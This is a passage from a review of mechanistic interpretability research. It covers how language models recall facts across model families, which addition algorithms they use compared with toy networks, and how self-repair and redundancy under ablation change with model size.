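The three-step account identifies the MLPs that enrich the subject in the first step, but it leaves largely unexplained how they get from a name to the right properties. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues tried to work this out neuron by neuron in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using facts about which sports athletes play. They could not break the lookup step into parts they could understand.

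The third step also turned out to be less tidy than a single query and reply. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai and colleagues, 2024) describes several mechanisms that each push towards the answer, often too weakly to produce it alone. Some heads read the subject and promote its properties, whether or not the question asks about them. Others read the relation and promote answers of the right type, whatever the subject is. Suppose the prompt is "The Colosseum is in the country of", with these invented contributions to the logits:

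| Source | "Italy" | "Rome" | "France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the subject | +2.0 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Heads that read the relation | +1.5 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Total | +3.5 | +2.2 | +1.6 |

"Italy" ranks first only when the contributions of the two groups of heads are added together. Even if an ablation halved everything the subject heads contribute, "Italy" would still lead with 2.5, ahead of "France" with 1.6. A researcher who ablated those heads one by one could easily conclude that none of them mattered.

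*Summing Up the Facts* also describes "mixed" heads, which read both the subject and the relation. It separates the two contributions by splitting each head's direct logit attribution by source token. For "Mike Trout plays the sport of", one mixed head's contribution from the name ranked the correct sport first, and its contribution from the relation ranked it second. But the relation tokens already contained some information about Trout. When an intervention kept that information out, the correct sport fell to fourth in the relation's contribution. For Michael Jordan, the same intervention moved it from second to first, so the size and direction of the effect depend on the prompt.

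*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the additive mechanisms as a refinement of the standard picture, which seems right. Mixed heads can still use the relation to select what to take from the subject. But the additive account rules out a single route that a researcher could follow from beginning to end, which makes models harder to compare. Two models could share every mechanism but differ in how much each one contributes, and a test that detects only the largest contribution would make them look unrelated.

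### Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* found the same overall pattern in GPT-J as in GPT-2 XL, except that the earliest attention layers also had a strong effect at the last subject token. This was an early sign that attention might matter more in other models. The paper attributed the effect to these layers recognising names made of several tokens. A further test, which froze attention while restoring other states, suggested that attention was not an important route for the fact itself.

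In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated causal tracing on 17 models with 0.12 to 14 billion parameters. They tested five GPT models, three Llama models, five models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, and four DeepSeek models, which are Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek trained further. They used 100 facts that each model recalled correctly and focused on the last token of the subject.

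When they restored activations, the early MLPs had the largest effects in most GPT models and in the Llama models, as Meng and colleagues would have predicted. In Qwen models, the early attention layers had a large effect as well. Choe and colleagues then restored the hidden state but froze one layer's attention or MLP in its noisy condition, choosing the layer where the effects were most concentrated. The figures show how much of the restoration's effect disappeared:

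| Model | Attention frozen | MLP frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the Qwen models depend on MLPs about as much as the Llama model does, and attention hardly matters. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can bypass one frozen attention layer through others. They therefore zeroed the output of five consecutive layers at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions were related to the subject. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the number fell substantially when they zeroed early MLPs. In the Qwen models, it also fell substantially when they zeroed early attention. They concluded that Qwen models store a substantial portion of their facts in early attention layers.

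That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Zeroing five layers can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to facts, and the score counts related words rather than correct answers. Early attention may also do preparation that the MLPs need to look up the fact, such as assembling the subject's name. Choe and colleagues tested one version of this objection by tracing 100 facts about subjects with single-token names. In the Qwen models, the effect was still stronger in early attention, so joining the pieces of a name can't be the whole explanation. Early attention seems to contribute more to recall in Qwen models, but these results don't show that it has replaced the MLPs.

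The pattern has exceptions. GPT-2 Large also showed an early attention effect, Llama-3.2-3B behaved like the Qwen models in the zeroing test, and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. But the difference doesn't look like an effect of size. Attention mattered in Qwen models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the DeepSeek models mostly resembled whichever family they were built from. Choe and colleagues also compared MLP width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, and none of these explained the difference on its own. A small Qwen model is therefore probably a better guide to recall in a large Qwen model than GPT-2 XL is.

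The depth at which recall takes place also varies. *Moir* (2026) traced the MLPs in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3 and OLMo2. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect peaked at layer 4 of 32, about an eighth of the way through, whereas the strongest early state in GPT-2 XL was about a third of the way through. Recall was spread over the most layers in OLMo2 and was most concentrated in Qwen3. The Qwen3 result is slightly at odds with the idea that Qwen models rely on attention, although *Moir* did not compare MLPs with attention and Qwen3 is a later series than the one Choe and colleagues tested. The base and instruction-tuned versions of each model had similar peaks, so instruction tuning appears not to move recall much.

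These comparisons mainly concern the first of the three steps. They don't show whether the relation and the answer reach the end of the prompt in the same order, or through the same kinds of attention head, in all of these model families. They also include no model above 14 billion parameters, although *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced two-step recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model.

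### Spread out or unreadable?

A fact is distributed if many components have to change before the model gets it wrong. Researchers can still interpret a distributed fact if they can say what those components contribute. The failure to explain the lookup step in the 2.8-billion-parameter model therefore doesn't show that facts are too widely distributed for anyone to interpret, though it encouraged that view.

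Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both properties in a study for Anthropic's Fellows programme, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model for their fact tracing. Earlier work had mostly described a neuron by the text that makes it fire. They looked instead at what it adds to the residual stream, which is always the same vector multiplied by the neuron's current activation:

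contribution = activation × fixed output vector.

They then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so the facts were spread out. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and Shone and Dunlap describe recall as running along several interpretable paths. This fits the additive account, in which many partial contributions support one answer.

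One neuron in layer 28 shows why the older approach could make such contributions look meaningless. It adds "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the prompts would see two unrelated subjects, and an automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention "John". More generally, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled.

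The finding only partly answers the question that the 2023 attempt could not resolve. Knowing that a neuron adds "basketball" explains its effect on the answer, but not how the earlier layers identify a particular name as a basketball player's. That part of the lookup may be a long list of memorised associations, with no shorter rule to find.

Some evidence suggests that people can describe when neurons fire, not just what they add. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, it simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token, and the simulated activations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage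 from removing the neuron. The study covers neurons in general and does not trace how the model recalls particular facts.

Larger models seem to use more neurons at a time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in its loss to 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose about twentyfold. These counts cover all kinds of prediction, so they don't show that any one fact is spread over twenty times as many neurons. But a complete description of a large model's computation would be longer, even if each neuron were as easy to interpret as in a small model.

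When a fact is spread across a model, it is also hard to tell whether an edit has removed it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous information, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model may therefore still contain a fact that it no longer gives as an answer, whether after unlearning or after a ROME edit that replaces the answer with a new one.

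## Does the addition algorithm of toy models appear in language models?

Researchers know exactly which algorithm some tiny networks learn for addition, so they can look for each of its steps in a language model. Language models with billions of parameters represent numbers in much the same way as these tiny networks. The evidence on whether they also add in the same way is incomplete, and much of it suggests that they use several rougher methods in parallel.

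### Adding by turning around a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means that totals wrap around to 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock. The network saw 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it got nearly all of the unseen pairs right. By then it was using this algorithm:

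1. The embedding turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, stored as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number *k*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values to get the angle of the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), with a matching formula for the sine.
3. The output weights give each candidate answer *c* the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right.

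With a single value of *w*, the second-best candidate would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the correct answer's 1. The network therefore used five values of *w*, or frequencies, and added up the scores. The wrong answers that score close to 1 differ from one frequency to the next, so only the right answer scores well on all five. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

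The same method gives the last digit of 36 + 59. On a circle with ten positions, one for each digit, each step is 36 degrees. The number 36 lands at 216 degrees, the position of 6, and 59 lands at 324 degrees, the position of 9. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5.

This circle can't tell 95 from 85 or 45. A circle of 100, with steps of 3.6 degrees, separates the tens but barely separates neighbouring numbers. Adding the scores from both circles picks out the right answer:

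| Candidate | Circle of 10 | Circle of 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 85 | 1.000 | 0.809 | 1.809 |
| 94 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 1.807 |
| 45 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 0.000 |

The decimal circles are only an illustration. The toy network's own frequencies had nothing to do with digits.

### A rival algorithm for the same task

Even a task this simple has more than one solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some used the method above, which they call the Clock. Others used a different one, the Pizza, which averages the positions of the two numbers and so arrives at a point inside the circle. Pairs with the same total have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The score becomes

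|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. In the sum 36 + 51, the last digits 6 and 1 lie opposite each other on a circle of ten, so their midpoint is the centre and every candidate digit scores 0. Networks that use the Pizza avoid this problem by combining several circles. In return, they need only absolute values, which an MLP computes easily, instead of multiplication.

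The Clock and Pizza methods both start from numbers arranged in a circle, and both can reach perfect accuracy. Zhong and colleagues told them apart by how well each method's formula fit the network's output scores, or logits. In a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent.

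They then varied how much the network could use attention. Networks with more attention tended to learn the Clock, but wider networks needed more of it to learn the Clock instead of the Pizza, so width alone can change which algorithm a network learns. Many networks used neither method, since only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, had circular representations.

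These results limit what researchers can infer about one model from another. A language model that adds correctly and arranges numbers in circles could be using the Clock, the Pizza, or something else. To show that it uses the Clock, researchers would have to find the multiplication in step 2.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for these steps in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 per cent.

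In all three models, the residual stream at a number was close to a combination of nine quantities: the number itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix because it circles while moving along a line. The period of 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the period of 10 tracks the last digit.

They used activation patching to check that GPT-J uses the helix. Swapping in the first number's state from another sum raised the logit of that sum's answer by up to 8.34. Patching in only the helix approximation raised it by up to 7.21. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions (principal components) raised it by 6.13. The summary did better than the helix on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the helix doesn't capture everything about how the model represents numbers.

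Periodic patterns are weak evidence on their own. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10, but a simple classifier could not read a number's last digit from its embeddings. The classifier scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

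Pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters pass this stricter test, with nearly perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. That range of sizes is unusually wide for a result about transfer, but the result concerns how models represent numbers, not how they add them. The periods seem to reflect how people write numbers. When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition in base 15, the classifier could instead read off remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15.

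### One algorithm or many rules of thumb

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three models use the Clock. They worked out the details in GPT-J, where a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication that is supposed to produce the helix for the sum. Finding that helix doesn't establish that the models use the Clock rather than the Pizza, since the Pizza also produces the sine and cosine of the sum's angle. The helix also had less causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use.

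In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and reached a different conclusion. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce it.

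Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one narrow rule, and they call the collection of rules a "bag of heuristics." For example, one neuron in Llama-3-8B is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it slightly raises the logit of 158, as do other neurons that follow unrelated rules.

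Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules matched the sum, reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training tested. Wrong answers occurred because the matching neurons added too little to the right answer's score, not because the rules failed to cover those sums.

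The two accounts largely describe the same components at different levels. Both studies examined late MLPs at the final position, and both included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. For example, a neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, and its activity is also a periodic function of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons as sums of periodic functions, and these approximations preserved about 75 per cent of the performance obtained with the real values.

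They do disagree about whether the neurons together implement one algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism, and the rules about ranges support this view. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already found a division between MLPs and attention that the Clock lacks. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), the MLPs used long periods to approximate the size of the answer, while attention used short periods to compute remainders.

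### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in a smaller 18-layer model, both from Anthropic. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph contains parallel paths:

- **The last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which in turn activates features for a sum ending in 5.
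- **The rough size.** Features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for a sum of about 92. There are versions of this path with different degrees of precision.

Only one number near 92 ends in 5, so the paths together give 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the sign of chosen features. Reversing the feature for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 while keeping the tens digit. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

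The lookup features serve the same purpose as multiplication in the Clock. A feature's input is a sum of one term for each number, and the feature is active when that sum is high enough. Suppose a feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for those two problems have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it would also have to be active for at least one of those, where the answer isn't 5. A model therefore can't get from separate digits to "the sum is 5" in a single step. The toy network multiplies sines and cosines as an intermediate step, whereas Haiku seems to have memorised the table of digit pairs.

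Ameisen and colleagues see their account as compatible with the helix, because separate calculations of size and remainder could be high- and low-precision versions of the Clock. But some important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit a periodic description. The features also come from a substitute that the researchers trained to replace the MLPs, and they may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

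The method transferred well between the two language models. The 18-layer model has similar families of features to Haiku's, but they are less precise, which may be why it gets 98.6 per cent of these sums right while Haiku gets 100 per cent.

### Months, weekdays and the limits of the toy model

Calendar questions are the closest to the toy network's task. Working out that six months after August is February is addition modulo 12, and language models represent the months in a circle. If the toy result carried over directly, a model would add months by moving around that circle.

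Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in an ordinary sum, and converts 14 to February in later layers. When they patched the relevant part of the model's state from the calendar question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. The patch often produced the correct total even when the model had named the wrong month. The addition happens in the MLP of layer 18, where the periods are 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. The circle of months doesn't appear at the final position until later layers.

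Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that MLP. The model uses these neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. They form clusters, each computing the sum for one period, just as most neurons in the toy network deal with a single frequency. The periodic representation of numbers therefore carried over, and in this model so did the specialisation of neurons by period. On present evidence, a single clean algorithm did not carry over, which fits the view that motifs transfer more reliably than whole circuits.

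The toy task may have allowed fewer alternative algorithms. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters only on ordinary addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the models read them in blocks of three, so each block of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000. All of these models learned the same periodic representations. When the numbers had up to three digits, each number was a single token, and the models did not need to compute remainders. Their representations varied with the random seed and the training method. With one of the two methods, one run learned to add unseen pairs and the other never did.

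## Do mechanisms become more redundant or spread out as models grow?

The evidence doesn't show a general trend towards more redundant or more spread-out mechanisms as models grow. Circuits grow with model size by some measures and shrink by others, and in the most direct comparison, larger Pythia models compensated for damage less well than smaller ones. Sceptics about transfer expect large models to have more backup components and to spread each task over more components. Either change would make a mechanism harder to isolate, even if the algorithm stayed the same.

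### Three properties that ablation can confuse

A mechanism is redundant if the model has more than one way of doing the same job and each works on its own. It is spread out if many components each do part of the job. Self-repair is the tendency of later components to make up for one that researchers have ablated.

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference. When researchers remove it, a backup head that was contributing nothing adds 1.5. The logit difference falls by only 0.5, so the ablation reports a quarter of the head's direct contribution. The rest is self-repair:

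self-repair = change in logit difference − change in the head's own contribution = −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5.

If four heads each added 0.5 and had no backup, removing one of them would also lower the total by 0.5. A second ablation distinguishes the two cases. Removing the head that has a backup, together with that backup, lowers the total by the full 2.0, while removing two of the four equal heads lowers it by 1.0.

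### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues had found backup name movers in GPT-2 small, but it was unclear whether larger models also compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. The researchers replaced one layer's attention or MLP output at a time with its output on other prompts, and compared the damage with the layer's direct contribution to the most likely token. For most layers and prompts, the damage was smaller than the contribution. Without compensation, one would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also break later components.

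They traced the gap to two responses. After they ablated an attention layer, a single later attention layer often contributed more, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout explains self-repair, but this model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

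*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single heads rather than whole layers, and ordinary text rather than facts. For many late heads in Pythia models, GPT-2 models and Llama-7B, later components partly compensated when the head was removed. The amount of compensation varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so a rule such as "later layers restore 70 per cent" doesn't hold for individual heads.

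Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation step. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and normalisation then magnifies everything that is left. A 2 per cent increase in scale, for example, widens a gap of 10 between two tokens' logits by 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as only a rough guide.

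Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds 1.0 and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the model loses only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for 10 per cent of one head's effect in over 40 per cent of cases. Which neurons do this depends on the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

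Rushing and Nanda also noticed, without testing it systematically, that previous-token and induction heads did not seem to be repaired. If so, ablation is more trustworthy for induction than for the name task, where several of the most important heads have backups.

### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that nothing switches on when a component fails, although the term "self-repair" suggests otherwise. They studied how four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict, so this mechanism is quite concentrated for models of that size.

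Instead of deleting those neurons, Ahmad and colleagues adjusted their signal in steps. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite verdict. Within that range, the contribution of a later component *r* was close to a straight line:

contribution of *r* = own(r) + γ(r) · λ.

If γ is negative, the component pushes against the signal even in the undamaged model, and pushes less as the signal weakens. A true backup would stay flat until the signal failed and then rise. Of 81 later neurons and other directions in the weights, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the responses at intermediate values fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). Ahmad and colleagues chose these directions for promoting or suppressing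 words about truth, so the proportions don't describe the models as a whole.

In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested also behaved as counterweights, so the same kind of response appears in a small model and in models more than 50 times as large. If this account is right, self-repair is mostly a side effect of components that constantly oppose one another, and training need not have produced backup components.

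GPT-2 may be a poor guide to how common such opposition is. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream when nothing is ablated. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2, where −1 means exact opposition. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. The other families showed it at different sizes, so whether a model shows it depends more on its family than on its number of parameters.

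### Larger Pythia models repair less

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair on the name task in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They removed the heads that attend to the right name and raise its score, starting with the strongest. Since the same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, they compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the logit difference. They then divided up the outcome exactly:

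loss at the output = removed contribution − release − backup − normalisation.

"Release" is the change in copy suppression heads, which normally lower the right name's score but lower it less after the damage. "Backup" is the net change in all other heads and MLPs.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total repair | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Loss at the output | about −0.05 | about 0.38 |
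| Share of the damage left after release | 27% | nearly 90% |
| Share of that remainder offset by other heads | about 80% | about 9% |

The smallest model slightly overcorrected, while the largest lost about three quarters of what the heads had contributed. The last row comes from a separate test with somewhat more damage, about 0.8. The same trend appeared in another model family, OPT, and when Gupta and colleagues stored the heads' weights at low precision instead of removing them.

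This is partly because the small model has more suppression to release. Before any damage, copy suppression heads reduce the logit difference by about 1.1 in Pythia-410M, but by only 0.2 in Pythia-12B. The four smaller models favour the right name more strongly in their middle layers than at the end, as if late heads were correcting an overshoot. The two largest models don't show this pattern. Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models form the answer more precisely to begin with, which is plausible but untested.

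This is good evidence against the idea that larger models always compensate better, but it comes from one easy task. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model repaired most of the damage on facts, so the amount of repair also depends on the task, the model and whether researchers remove heads or whole layers. The role of copy suppression in Pythia is unsettled. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads help with the name task, while the heads that Gupta and colleagues counted work against the right answer. The two studies may have selected different heads.

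### Circuit size as a count and as a share

Tigges and colleagues found that larger Pythia models tend to use more components. Bayat Makou and colleagues counted edges instead, in circuits that the ACDC algorithm extracted for two tasks. In the copying task, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and must produce the target. In the other task, it must make a verb agree with its subject. The counts for copying are calculated from the average shares:

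| Model | Edges in the model | Share kept, copying | Edges kept, copying | Edges kept, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | about 410 | 30 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | about 1,410 | 99 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | about 3,550 | 133 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | about 910 | 151 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | about 2,260 | 386 |

The number of possible edges in a model rises roughly with the square of the number of components, so a circuit's share of those edges would fall as models grow even if the circuit stayed the same size. The falling shares therefore don't show that circuits become more compact. Pythia-1B doesn't follow this downward trend because it has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410M.

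Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B make the fairest comparison because they have the same number of layers and heads. In Pythia-1.4B, the copying circuit is more than a third smaller than in Pythia-410M, and the agreement circuit is nearly three times as large. Even these differences may not mean much, because Bayat Makou and colleagues chose ACDC's cut-off separately for each model, and moving it by one step changed the size of a copying circuit by a factor of two to three.

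### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared copying circuits for rarer and more common words. The circuits' edges differed somewhat, but edges found for only one frequency also helped with the others. Adding these edges to those common to all conditions improved accuracy on other frequencies by 81 to 97 per cent as much as it did on the frequency where they were found. In models with at least 160 million parameters, edges shared by three or more of the five conditions were enough to recover practically all of the full circuit's accuracy.

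They also repeated the search on new samples of words of the same frequency. In Pythia-70M, 68 to 73 per cent of a circuit's edges appeared in all three searches, compared with 21 to 27 per cent in Pythia-1.4B. Yet a circuit from one sample worked about as well on the others, with relative accuracy between 0.99 and 1.02 in every model.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. They used six models in which separate ablations had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

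The falling agreement between searches is the best sign here that redundancy grows with size. If a model has two routes that are each good enough, ACDC can delete either one, and which one it deletes depends on tiny differences between samples. A larger model with more routes would give more varied results. But the algorithm is also noisy, and many of the edges it keeps may matter very little. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that showing a model contains parallel mechanisms would require ablating several circuits in that model. One search per model is not enough to compare a small model with a large one, because two searches in Pythia-1.4B already disagree about most edges.

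### Attention design and size

Venkatesh argues that the design of a model's attention matters more than the model's size. In standard multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads in each layer but four key-value heads, so seven query heads share each one. Each query head still computes its own attention pattern, but all seven in a group copy from the same values.

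Venkatesh removed heads one after another, most important first, until performance had fallen by 80 per cent:

| Model | Choosing a name | Induction | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The figures for facts include only facts that every model in the family knew. Model size has no consistent effect within either family, but the gap between the families is large. Venkatesh attributes the gap to shared key-value heads, because removing one disables every query head that depends on it.

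That explanation also means the counts aren't directly comparable, because removing one key-value head in these Qwen models silences six or seven query heads, while removing one head in Pythia silences only one. The six removals for induction in Qwen2.5-7B could have disabled up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 disabled in Pythia-6.9B. Some of the apparent concentration therefore comes from removing more query heads at a time. This can't explain the whole gap for facts, where one removal in Qwen does as much harm as 50 or more in Pythia.

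For names and facts, however, the decisive heads in the two larger Qwen models are in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer depends on the output of these heads, so removing them may break the model's handling of text in general. Venkatesh found that ablating a random head in a middle layer did no damage, but that control can't rule out a general breakdown caused by ablating layer 0. A better control would measure how the same ablation affects the model's performance on ordinary text or an unrelated task. The induction result is less open to this objection, because the heads with high induction scores in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B are mostly in the middle of the network.

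Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe. In addition, the prompts about facts were sentence completions for Pythia but questions for Qwen. A proper test of the explanation would need two models that differ only in their attention.

Some of the results are uncertain. Venkatesh describes an abrupt change in how Qwen2.5 models recall facts between 0.5B and 1.5B, but the text gives eight ablations for the smaller model and the results table gives only one. The models do seem to differ, since removing all of layer 0 reduced accuracy by only 36 per cent in the 0.5B model, compared with over 90 per cent in the larger two. Pythia-160M did worse than chance on the induction test, although Bayat Makou and colleagues found that it copies repeated sequences with at least 93 per cent accuracy. Their prompts repeat five words instead of one,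 which may make the pattern easier to recognise.

### Consistency and specificity

Whether a mechanism looks compact or spread out also depends on the unit researchers count. Li and Subramani compared whole components with individual MLP neurons in models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10 per cent of units by estimated effect. The task's circuit consisted of the units that made this top 10 per cent for at least half the prompts.

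Consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. It is high if the model uses the same parts each time it performs the task. Specificity is the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit, minus the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

| Unit | Search method | Consistency (median) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
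| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

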